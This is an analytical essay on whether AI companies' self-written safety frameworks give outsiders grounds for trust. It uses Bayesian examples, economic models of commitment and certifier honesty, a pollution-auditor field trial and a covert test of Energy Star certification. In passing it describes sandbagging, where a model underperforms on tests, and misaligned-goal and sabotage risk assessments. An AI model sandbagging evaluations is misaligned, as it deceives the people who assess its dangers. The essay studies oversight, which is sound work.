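# Can self-certification be trusted when the certifier controls the standard?

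## Who writes the standard, who checks it and who can change it

Self-certification is an organisation's declaration, based on its own assessment, that it meets a standard. A standard is a written set of requirements for judging a product, a practice or an organisation. The leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) certify themselves. They write and publish documents that state which abilities of an AI model would be dangerous and what precautions each ability calls for. They then judge their own models against those documents, which they can also rewrite. It is an open question whether such a declaration gives anyone outside the company a reason to trust it.

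In early 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a rule that once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research, the company had to set out the risks of the model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had mitigated them. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross this threshold. It added that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with a rewritten one. This order of events does not prove bad faith, and Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway because it did not want to rely on those assessments alone. But the same company set the threshold, judged whether its model had crossed it, and could change the threshold before the next model.

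### The vocabulary of conformity assessment

Other industries have long argued about who should check whom, and they have a settled vocabulary for it. It comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which develop technical standards for worldwide use. ISO/IEC (2020) define conformity assessment as a demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements, and classify it by the position of whoever does it.

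In a first-party assessment, the checker is the organisation that provides the thing being assessed, or is itself the thing being assessed. In a second-party assessment, the checker has a user's interest in the thing. ISO/IEC include buyers in this category, along with consumer organisations and regulators who enforce product law on consumers' behalf. In a third-party assessment, the checker is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. ISO/IEC still class an outside consultant's work as first-party if the consultant acts on behalf of the assessed company and under its control.

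A statement of conformity is called a declaration when a first party makes it, and a certification only when a third party does. "Self-certification" is therefore strictly a contradiction in terms, although the word is too common to avoid. ISO defines a certificate, for the general public, as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. Accreditation, one level higher, is an authoritative body's formal finding that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. It is not compulsory, and ISO points out that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable.

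Independence means freedom from another organisation's control or authority, while impartiality means objectivity about the outcome. A certifier can be independent without being impartial, because somebody pays for the certificate. In a presentation on software security, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology acknowledges that third parties have no interest in the transaction between seller and buyer but do have a financial interest in the assessment.

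### Four powers behind one word

The word "certification" makes people think of the check. In the same presentation, NIST divides the subject into four questions: how a product should perform, how anyone knows that it does, who says so, and what assurance there is that it still will next week. None of them covers who may rewrite the requirement. This hardly matters for most products, since a kettle manufacturer cannot change the electrical safety standard on its own, but it matters a great deal for AI companies. It helps to distinguish four powers.

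Whoever writes the standard decides what counts as dangerous and how much precaution is enough. Whoever checks against it decides whether a given model meets it, which takes judgement when the wording is loose. Amendment power is the power to change, suspend or replace the standard. A company with this power can undo the effect of a strict check by removing a requirement it is about to fail. Whoever controls publication decides what everybody else learns. An outside examiner may find a serious fault, but if the company can withhold the finding, it can keep the public from learning about it.

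ISO/IEC define some of these roles. The owner of an assessment scheme is responsible for developing and maintaining it. A member takes part in developing, revising or approving its rules, whereas a participant only operates under them. ISO/IEC allow the owner to be an assessment body as well, so some concentration of roles is normal. An AI company that applies its own rules to its own models concentrates them further, because it is the owner, the assessor and the object of the assessment. ISO/IEC also state that the requirements for an audit come before the audit. A company that can amend its rules can satisfy this for each model and still change the requirements before the next one.

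The two powers that people discuss most, writing and checking, give four combinations.

| | The company does the check | An independent body does the check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else wrote the standard | A manufacturer tests its own appliance against a published technical standard and declares that it conforms | A certification body audits a factory against ISO 9001, the standard for quality management |
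| The company wrote the standard | An AI company judges its new model against its own safety document | A clothing brand hires auditors to check whether it kept its own environmental pledges |

Most people think of the top right cell when they hear "certified". The separation there is quite strict, because ISO develops the standard but issues no certificates, and outside bodies do the certifying. The top left cell is less familiar to the public but common in commerce. StandardsPortal's *U.S. Conformity Assessment System* lists the supplier's declaration of conformity, which is based on the manufacturer's own testing, among the first-party methods used in the United States. The manufacturer may be wrong or dishonest, but a competitor or a customer can repeat the test against the same standard. In the bottom row, the company controls the standard. An auditor of the clothing brand can establish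 that it kept its pledges but has no say over whether the pledges were worth anything.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is an AI company's own published standard for which model capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards they require. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example, and its cybersecurity rules show how the parts of a framework connect.

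OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks a capability most closely if the capability can be measured and could plausibly cause such harm. The harm must also be one that was not possible with older tools, such as those of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three fields met these conditions in 2025: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

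For each field the company then sets capability thresholds, the levels at which a dangerous capability requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". A model is at the "High" level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating entire attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". One way to reach the "Critical" level is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, all without human help.

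No test directly measures whether a model "removes existing bottlenecks", so staff run narrower tests that should indicate when it may have reached the threshold, and they interpret the results. A model might perform worse in tests than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans to find a testing method that overcomes this problem or else assume a cautious upper bound for the model's true ability.

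The result determines which safeguards are required. At the High level, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, and security controls while it develops it. At the Critical level, it must have safeguards during development, whether or not it intends to release the model. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would suffice at the Critical level, and until it did, the framework required a halt to further development at that level. This rule is severe, but OpenAI controls how long the halt lasts, because it ends once OpenAI has specified the missing safeguards and met them.

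At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

The last step is a published report. Anthropic has promised to issue its version, the Risk Report, every three to six months. It should cover the evidence about what the models can do, the mitigations in place, and why the company believes the benefits justify the remaining risk.

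Frameworks differ in how tightly they tie safeguards to thresholds. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if they were above them and the prescribed safeguards were in place. The current edition relies more on written arguments that the risk is acceptable. Outsiders can check the older type of rule more easily, provided the threshold is clear enough to check.

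### Who holds the powers at an AI company

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, is unusually explicit about who can write and change it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in the company's governance. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and log what changed, so outsiders can see that a rule has changed, but they have no right to advance notice or a vote. Anthropic has used its power to change the policy, whose change log lists nine versions in less than three years.

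Anthropic also does the checking internally. Its experts assess the risks and draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic needs explicit approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that it adds little to the risk other developers already create.

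Anthropic publishes the report and may redact it for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to withhold dangerous details. It discloses that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, which makes it harder to maintain a misleading public version.

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether the outcomes were sound. A fuller external review is required when a report covers "highly capable" models and is significantly redacted, and the trust can request one at other times. The reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic, the trust must approve their selection, and they may publish anything except confidential information. These are substantial concessions on checking and publishing, but whether the fuller review is required depends in part on the judgment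 of the company under review. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and its officers, its board or the trust judge whether the redactions are significant.

As described above, the people who recommend, decide and oversee at OpenAI all belong to the company. Google DeepMind also maintains its own framework, and introduced a further type of capability level in a note added in April 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Typically, then, the developer holds all four powers and decides what role outsiders have.

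### The case for letting developers write their own standards

There are serious reasons for this arrangement. The first is that developers see their models months before anybody else does and know how they were built. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported days-old results from internal evaluations of Astra, a model the company had not yet released. OpenAI had concluded only the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it said so publicly. An outside body with the access such bodies usually have would be unlikely to move that fast. The episode also shows that a company's check on itself can produce an inconvenient answer.

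Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail, in advance, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which mitigations will be enough. An official body writing a standard would face the same uncertainty, and precise wording might hide it. Experience in other fields points the same way. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, draws on interviews with experts from fields including aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices. It reports that certification was consistently among the last elements of governance to mature. Standards and methods of assessment had to develop first, and in 2023 many of the relevant AI standards were still in draft.

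Fixed rules also become outdated in a field that changes this fast. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations with a safety margin defined as a sixfold increase in scale, but the company found that its techniques could not make confident predictions across that margin. The policy also called for evaluations every three months. Anthropic once exceeded that interval by three days, and says the delay gave its teams time to improve the tests. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility, which seems reasonable in this instance because a rule that forces hurried tests is not obviously safer.

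The alternatives also have drawbacks. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration considered requiring certification before AI models are released, and its *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) reports the concern that this would favour established companies over new entrants. This objection has less force if only the few most capable models need certification, an approach supported by several of those who advised the agency, including OpenAI.

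These reasons show that developers must have a large part in writing the standard and that somebody must be able to revise it quickly, but not that the same company should also make the final decisions on revisions, its own compliance and what becomes public. Anthropic nearly concedes this. It says the best way to implement its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern the process and determine whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate. Its stated reason is that one actor's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

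When a company declares a model to be below its threshold, readers cannot tell from the declaration whether the model lacks the dangerous ability, the tests failed to find it, or the company set the threshold where the model would pass. The wording of a framework cannot remove this doubt. As long as compliance requires little sacrifice, a careful company and a careless one can publish much the same document and follow it equally well. They should behave differently only when the standard is binding, meaning that it requires a sacrifice the company would not otherwise make, such as delaying a profitable release. That is also when the company has the strongest motive to use its power to amend the standard. The evidence has to show whether self-written standards hold under that pressure, and whether an outside check makes much difference if the company keeps the powers to amend and to publish.

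## What theory says a self-written standard can show

The value of a pass depends on how often the developer would have announced one anyway. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, quantifies this. The following example uses assumed numbers.

### What a pass is worth when the developer can change the standard

Suppose half of 200 developers are safe, so an outsider gives one picked at random a 0.5 probability of being safe. All 200 take a fixed test, which safe developers pass 95% of the time and unsafe ones 10% of the time. On average, 95 safe developers and 10 unsafe ones pass, so a pass raises the probability that a developer is safe to 95/105, or about 0.90.

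Now suppose that developers can change the standard, and that 80% of those that would otherwise fail rewrite it quietly and then pass. Of the developers that would have failed, 4 of the 5 safe ones and 72 of the 90 unsafe ones now pass. The pass rate becomes 0.99 for safe developers and 0.82 for unsafe ones. After seeing a pass, the outsider puts the probability that the developer is safe at about 0.55, hardly above the starting point. If every failing developer rewrites the standard, all developers pass and a pass gives the outsider no information.

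More accurate evaluations help outsiders little as long as the developer can quietly change what counts as passing. Even if every safe developer passed the original test and every unsafe one failed it, rewriting the standard at the same rate would limit the probability that a developer who passes is safe to about 0.56.

Suppose next that every revision is public. A developer that passes under the unrevised standard again has a 0.90 probability of being safe, because only developers that met the original wording can pass this way. Passes under a revised standard come from 4 safe developers and 72 unsafe ones, so the probability is about 0.05, the same as after an outright failure on the fixed test. If only failing developers revise, a revision reveals the failure, so they gain nothing by revising.

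Real developers also revise their standards for good reasons, such as correcting a mistake or replacing an outdated test. If 30% of the developers that would have passed anyway also revise, then on average 32.5 safe developers and 75 unsafe ones pass after revising, and the probability that such a developer is safe rises to about 0.30.

| What the outsider sees | Share of safe developers | Share of unsafe developers | Probability that the developer is safe |
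|---|---|---|---|
| A pass, when nobody can revise | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| A pass, when 80% of failing developers secretly revise | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| A pass, when all failing developers secretly revise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| An unrevised pass, when revisions are public | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| A revised pass, when only failing developers revise | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| A revised pass, when 30% of passing developers revise too | 0.325 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

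Outsiders can therefore learn a lot from a public log of revisions, but mainly while innocent revisions are rare. If every passing developer also revised before each release, no unrevised passes would remain, and a revised pass would give 0.55, the same as if the changes were secret. Outsiders would then need to know whether the model would have passed under the old wording, which they cannot learn from a list of changes. A developer could show this by reporting its result under both versions.

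A log also records only changes of wording. When a threshold depends on judgement, as OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity does, a company can interpret it more leniently, which can have the same effect as rewriting it but leaves no entry in the log. The secret rows of the table then apply even to a company that publishes every amendment.

### Why a sincere promise can fail later

The example treats the 80% as a fixed habit. Economists have modeled central banks in a similar way. In *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003) describe an authority that makes the best plan it can, is tempted to abandon it and gives in with a constant probability. They call this quasi commitment, and it ranges from complete commitment to complete discretion. But a constant probability doesn't explain why the authority gives in.

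The classic explanation is time inconsistency, which means that the best plan to announce today may no longer be the best one to follow when the time comes. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, call a policy consistent if the choice in each period is the best one available, given past decisions and given that later choices will be made the same way. They prove that such a policy generally gives a worse result than a rule, even when everybody agrees on the goal and the policymaker knows the effects of each action.

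One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, so it might announce that it will never pay for dams. But once people have built houses, dams become worth their cost. Builders foresee this, so they build anyway, and the government then pays for the dams. Patents raise the same problem. The promise of a patent encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, society would gain from letting everybody copy it.

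In their two-period version, what people do in the first period depends on the policy they expect in the second. By the second period, first-period behaviour is fixed, so a policymaker choosing afresh ignores how expectations of the policy affected it. The best plan made at the start would have taken that effect into account. The fresh choice matches that plan only if expectations had no effect on earlier behaviour, or if that behaviour made no difference to the outcome.

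A safety framework fits this pattern quite well. A developer promises to hold back any model above a threshold until its safeguards are ready. Because of this promise, legislators may postpone a law and cautious researchers may take jobs there. By the time a model crosses the threshold, the company has already had much of the benefit but has yet to give anything up by holding back. Amending the promise can then look sensible even to people who made it sincerely. Kydland and Prescott similarly argue that government discretion does harm without the officials being "stupid or evil".

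Discretion can also hurt whoever has it. In Kydland and Prescott's account of inflation, a government can lower unemployment only by producing more inflation than people expect. People learn to expect the attempt, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra jobs. Likewise, if everyone expects a developer to amend its standard, the standard earns it no trust, and the developer might do better if it could give up the power to amend it.

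Two of Kydland and Prescott's assumptions fit AI companies poorly. First, their policymaker pursues the public good, whereas a company also has profits and rivals to consider, which give it reasons to amend its standard that the model leaves out. Second, their public forecasts policy fairly well, but most people affected by AI have never read a safety framework, let alone guessed when the developer might change it. A developer could therefore be trusted for some time to keep a promise that it would not keep, which the model's forward-looking public would not allow.

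"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) recommends simple rules, so that everyone notices a departure from them, and a slow process for changing them in all but emergencies, such as a two-year delay before a new rule takes effect. Anthropic's policy doesn't guarantee any advance notice of changes. But two years would be too long for AI, because it would have kept Anthropic's sixfold safety margin in force well after the company had found it unworkable.

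### Leaving the rule at a price

Economists describe this problem as a trade-off between credibility and flexibility. The harder a promise is to break, the more believable it is, but the less it can adapt to circumstances. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, point out that policymakers hold back from strong commitments because the penalty for deviating from them is greater. Vague wording in a safety framework is therefore ambiguous evidence, since it may come from a company that plans to evade its promises or from one that takes them seriously enough to fear making them.

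Lohmann's 1992 model of central banking offers a middle way, which is to permit escape but penalize it. As Mihov and Sibert (2002) explain in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, the government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, but it can override the banker if it accepts a penalty. In normal times an override is not worth the penalty, and inflation stays low. When a large shock hits the economy, the threat of an override becomes believable and the banker responds to the shock. Lohmann showed that this works better than appointing a fully independent banker, whether that banker shares society's preferences or dislikes inflation more.

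An AI developer could likewise keep the right to suspend its standard but pay a penalty, such as a forfeited deposit, each time it did so. It would then comply whenever compliance cost less than the penalty and suspend the standard otherwise. If there were no penalty, the standard would never be binding. An unlimited penalty would force the company to obey even a rule it had found to be dangerous.

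Lohmann's government weighs the good of society, so it pays the exit price when society has most to gain. But a developer weighs its own gain, so it would be most willing to pay when a model is commercially valuable. A model's commercial value doesn't show that the standard is mistaken, and a more valuable model may well be more dangerous to everybody else. An exit price would therefore discourage trivial amendments, but it wouldn't distinguish justified amendments from profitable ones.

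Mihov and Sibert also object that Lohmann's result requires the government to set both the banker's preferences and the penalty for an override exactly, which they consider implausible. They add that no one can define precisely what justifies an escape. The UK Treasury may instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances", but people will disagree about what those are, and an opportunistic government can claim that they exist. They also cite other economists' argument that asking a government to punish its central bank merely moves the time-inconsistency problem to the government. The problem is worse for a self-written standard, because a developer with full amendment power can also amend the penalty for departing from it.

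Their own proposal is a committee of independent officials with overlapping terms. Some members, whom they call hawks, always vote for zero inflation. Others, the doves, would like to create surprise inflation to raise output, but a newly appointed dove may vote like a hawk to gain a reputation for toughness. This is attractive when shocks are small, but a large shock makes the reputation less likely to be worth the lost output, so doves become more likely to vote for surprise inflation. Good behaviour in quiet times is therefore weak evidence of how anyone at a central bank or an AI company will behave under pressure. A company could copy the committee, but it would benefit only if the members could outvote the executives and keep their seats afterwards.

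### When a reputation is worth protecting

A company with full amendment power may still keep its standard if breaking it would cost too much trust. A small calculation shows when. Let b be the yearly value of being trusted, such as extra sales or lighter regulation, and let d be the discount factor, which is what the company would accept today in place of one unit a year from now. Suppose that keeping the standard carries a one-off cost, and that a company that breaks it loses all trust from next year onwards. The loss is then

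b·d + b·d² + b·d³ + … = b·d/(1 − d)

and the company keeps the standard as long as the cost of compliance is below this sum. With b = 10, the limit is 90 at d = 0.9 but only 10 at d = 0.5.

The discount factor, d, reflects both the company's patience and the chance that it will still be able to benefit from its reputation. A company might have a d of 0.9 in a secure market. If it sees a 44% chance each year that a rival will make its position worthless, its d falls to about 0.5, and the most it will pay to keep its word falls by almost 90%.

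Competition therefore tends to lower d, especially when a company believes that a race will be decided within a few years. Its effect on b is less certain. If all the rivals publish similar standards, or if customers choose by price and ability, being trusted brings little extra business. But if customers care about safety and can easily switch, competition raises b, because a monopolist would keep most of its customers after a breach. Competition also makes a company lose more by complying, because delaying a release lets a rival get ahead.

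The condition limits what anyone can conclude from a good record. If a developer gave up 20 to protect its reputation, its limit was above 20, but this doesn't show what it would do if compliance cost 100. As models become more valuable, delaying them becomes more expensive, so a developer could keep every promise for years and then break the first one that is really costly, without any change of character.

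The simple formula also overstates the effect of reputation. If the cost of compliance returns every year, the limit falls from b·d/(1 − d) to b·d. With b = 10, that is 9 at d = 0.9 and 5 at d = 0.5. If outsiders discover only one breach in five, the limit for a one-off cost at d = 0.9 falls from 90 to 18. The formula also assumes that those who lose trust can penalise the company. Customers can leave, but most of the people whom a dangerous model would put at risk are not customers.

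Legal penalties can also deter breaches. *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*, by Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston, models organisations that buy certification for their own statements and are sometimes better off lying. In the model, making the organisation itself liable for misstatements strongly deters them and increases outsiders' trust. Such liability would help against a company that falsely claims to have met its standard, but would help less against one that openly lowers the standard and then truthfully reports a pass.

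### Why a paid certifier may reveal almost nothing

Even an outside certifier that makes its money by selling certificates does not necessarily gain from telling the public much. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied an intermediary that examines the quality of sellers' goods and chooses how much to reveal. In the class of markets he considers, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and it can still capture much of the gain from trade.

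A certifier can profit without disclosing anything about quality. Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, each seller knows its own quality, and buyers pay what they expect a good to be worth. The certifier offers every seller the same certificate for 50. Buyers assume that a seller without a certificate has the worst possible quality and offer it nothing. Since nearly all sellers buy the certificate, buyers treat certified goods as average and pay 50 for them. Sellers give that entire 50 to the certifier just to avoid being taken for the worst, and buyers learn nothing about quality.

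The same logic can apply to safety frameworks even when there is no fee. Once every leading developer has a framework, a company without one looks reckless, so even a careless company will write one.

However, a certifier may have a good reason to issue only a pass or fail. Harbaugh and Rasmusen argue in *Coarse Grades* that less detailed grades can inform the public by encouraging more firms to take part. If a certifier published every detail, firms with middling results might stay away. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product has met a standard for low energy use, while the EnergyGuide label, which is compulsory for large appliances, gives exact figures. This suggests caution about reading a bare "pass" as a sign of bad faith, particularly in a voluntary scheme.

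Lizzeri's model also rests on conditions that do not hold for AI companies. His certifier can discover a product's true quality and commit to a disclosure rule, but nobody can yet reliably measure how dangerous a new AI model is, and a company that certifies itself can change what it discloses. His sellers have a fixed quality, while developers choose how much to spend on safety. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) lets sellers choose their quality and reaches a more favourable result. The certifier gives buyers better information, so sellers have more reason to make good products, although quality remains lower than it would be if buyers knew everything.

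Lizzeri's sellers also know exactly how good their product is, whereas AI developers run evaluations because they don't. Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, study sellers that have only an informed guess. They separate what the seller already believes from what a new test would reveal to everybody, including the seller. A monopoly certifier gets sellers to reveal all of their private beliefs by offering certificates at different prices and letting buyers see which one each seller picks. But it limits the information from new tests, even though testing costs it nothing.

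A certifier may withhold an informative test from doubtful sellers so that it can charge confident ones more. The test is worth more to a confident seller, who expects a good result, than to a doubtful one. If the certifier offered it to the doubtful seller at a lower price, the confident seller would be tempted to pose as doubtful, and the certifier would have to give the confident seller a discount to prevent this. Withholding the test avoids the discount. In Celik and Strausz's worked example, the certifier does best by running no informative test at all.

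They conclude that regulators should concentrate on getting certifiers to produce new information. The certifier they study is a monopolist that serves many sellers, so the result does not apply directly to a developer testing its own model. It does bear on plans to hire outside certifiers for AI, because the public needs to learn things about a model that its developer may not know either, and a profit-seeking certifier may have little reason to find them out.

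### When a certifier stays honest

Lizzeri assumes that the certifier never lies, though it may disclose little. In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004), a working paper that a journal published the following year, the certifier can lie for money. In each period, a new producer offers one item whose quality is between 0 and 1. Consumers learn the quality only after using the item. The certifier can test it honestly for a fee, or take a bribe and certify it as perfect. If consumers ever catch a false certificate, they never believe that certifier again.

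As in the reputation condition, the certifier stays honest only if the future profits from honest work are worth at least as much as the bribe. If testing costs nothing and the certifier charges the ordinary monopoly fee of 0.25, it earns 0.125 per period on average, while the most tempting bribe is 0.75, six times as much. Honesty then requires a discount factor of at least 0.86.

Strausz also allows for bribes to lose some of their value, because secret payments are risky and often take awkward forms such as side contracts. If the certifier gets only half the value of each bribe, a discount factor of 0.75 is enough. Self-certification is the extreme case in which nothing is lost, because the producer and the certifier are the same firm. His example is Sony Pictures, which paid a fine of $325,000 for inventing favourable reviews of its own films. It attributed the reviews to a real newspaper,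 which suggests it knew that its own praise would carry little weight.

A producer that sells repeatedly can also build its own reputation for honesty. Strausz compares this with outside certification in a model where several long-lived producers take turns selling. If testing is free and there are at least three producers, an outside certifier can stay honest at lower discount factors than the producers can, even if bribes lose none of their value. A certifier that cheats risks future fees from every producer but collects a bribe from only one. This is the strongest argument for third-party assessment in these models, and it does not assume that certifiers are inherently more honest than producers.

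In Strausz's model, honest certification requires high fees, because a certifier with little future income has little to lose by lying. Strausz warns that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the 2002 US law that separated auditing from consulting to make auditors more independent, might have made them easier to corrupt by reducing the income an honest auditor could expect. In his model, competition at the lowest fee that still supports honesty leaves a single certifier doing all the work. Lizzeri found that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. The results differ because Lizzeri's certifiers compete over how much true information to reveal, while Strausz's can sell false certificates. Anyone planning to license several AI certifiers would have to consider both effects.

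Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that a certifier can reduce the threat of capture by publishing less precise information, because this limits the bribes that producers and certifiers can agree on. More detailed public ratings are therefore not automatically safer, although vague ones give outsiders less information.

For AI, Strausz's least realistic assumption is that a product's true quality always becomes known after use. People who eat wrongly certified food may eventually fall ill, but a model with a dangerous ability may operate for years without anybody exploiting it, so a false certificate would go unpunished. Strausz notes that imperfect detection calls for a more complicated theory. He also assumes that producers have no lasting influence over the certifier. An AI certifier would have a few very large clients, and each could threaten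 to take away years of fees, which is a familiar worry with credit rating agencies.

Strausz's quality scale is also fixed, so neither the producer nor the certifier can change what a score of 0.8 means. If the developer could quietly rewrite the standard, outsiders would be back to the 0.55 in the worked example, even with an honest certifier.

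## Experiments and covert tests on certifiers

In Strausz's model, a certifier stays honest only while honest work pays at least as well as taking a bribe. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested something similar on working pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* reports their two-year trial, which changed how auditors got clients, how they were paid and how they were supervised.

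### How factories bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced third-party environmental audits because government inspections seemed to be failing. A plant with high pollution potential had to hire a private audit firm, which visited in three seasons each year, measured pollutants in air and water, and sent a yearly report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed degrees in relevant subjects and recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors whose reports proved inaccurate.

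But each plant chose its auditor and paid it. Plants could shop around for a favourable report, so auditors with a reputation for leniency got more business. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average (roughly $480 at the time), although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. Before the trial, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable.

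The trial covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, plants could no longer choose their auditor. The researchers assigned one at random. The auditor's fee came from a central pool and was the same whatever the report said. The fee was 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of real measurements and left a modest profit.

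The researchers also had staff from independent engineering colleges check the auditors' work. The staff visited plants unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the original visit. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen, but in the first year there was no stated penalty for doing badly.

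In the second year, the researchers tied each auditor's pay to its accuracy, measured by how far its readings differed from the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To measure the effect, the researchers also had to know the actual conditions at plants under the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges back-checked a sample of those plants without warning the auditors or giving the regulator the results.

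### False passes just below the limit

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney gases. They put 73% of plants in a narrow band between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found that 59% of readings were over the limit and only 19% were in that band. An auditor inventing a reading has good reason to choose one just below the limit, because it passes without looking unusual.

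Across all pollutants, about 56% of back-check readings were within the limits, compared with about 85% of the auditors' readings. The difference of 29 percentage points consists of false passes, which the new system reduced by about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new system put 39% of particulate readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

The evidence as a whole suggests that the new arrangement mattered more than the character of the auditors. The researchers could test whether the new system had attracted more honest firms because some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the new system. When the researchers compared the same firms' readings with back-checks, for which they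 had far less data, the estimated improvement was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

The trial can't show which change produced the effect, because the researchers introduced the changes together. They doubt that some of them would have achieved much alone. An auditor could collect the higher fee and keep inventing readings if there were no back-checks. Even with back-checks, it would profit from a reputation for leniency if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

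Pay for accuracy began a year after the other changes. The pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to those under the old system. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because the researchers did not randomise the timing, and something else might have changed.

The higher basic fee was probably not the main cause of the improvement. It gave auditors 21,000 rupees more than the usual price, but the researchers estimate that actually doing the work added about 26,000 to their costs. Strausz argued that certifiers need high fees so that they have something to lose. The Gujarat auditors had little extra profit to lose, yet most of the false passes disappeared, which suggests that independence from the client and the risk of detection can prevent many false passes without generous fees. This is relevant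 to how AI evaluators are selected and paid, but the trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

### Cleaner plants, but hardly more compliance

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimate for air was too small to distinguish from chance. The result also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimated reduction by almost half, though the researchers give reasons to think those readings are genuine.

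The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, apparently because plants responded to the limit that the regulator enforced, which was much looser than the written one. According to its own records, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was over the limit by less than half, but in over 70% when a reading was more than ten times the limit.

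Accurate reports can therefore change behaviour, but only as far as someone acts on them. Honest auditors also need access to the plants, and in each year of the trial around three in ten plants submitted no audit, although the law threatened them with closure. The effect on pollution was smaller among plants that submitted reports, which suggests that some of the dirtiest plants under the old system stayed out of the audits.

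The trial is strong evidence about third-party assessment because the back-checkers could repeat the auditors' measurements. No comparable instrument exists for most of the dangerous abilities of AI models. Two competent, honest evaluators may disagree about a model, and it would then be hard to decide whose pay to cut.

### Fifteen certificates for products that did not exist

The auditors in Gujarat stood, at least formally, between the plant and the regulator. In 2009, the US Energy Star label for low energy use had no such intermediary for most products. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Energy ran the programme and published its requirements, and manufacturers reported that their own products met them.

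The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested the Energy Star certification programme with false applications. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators set up four fictitious companies with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became official partners within two weeks and got access to the programme's logos before they had any approved products. The investigators then submitted 20 invented products. The programme certified 15, rejected two and had not responded on the other three when the investigation ended.

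For most of the 15, the only evidence was the efficiency data the applicant had entered on a form. A computer monitor passed within 30 minutes and a refrigerator within a day. The investigators claimed that a dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than any similar product on the programme's list. Officials asked whether the figure was correct and accepted an e-mail from the investigators as confirmation.

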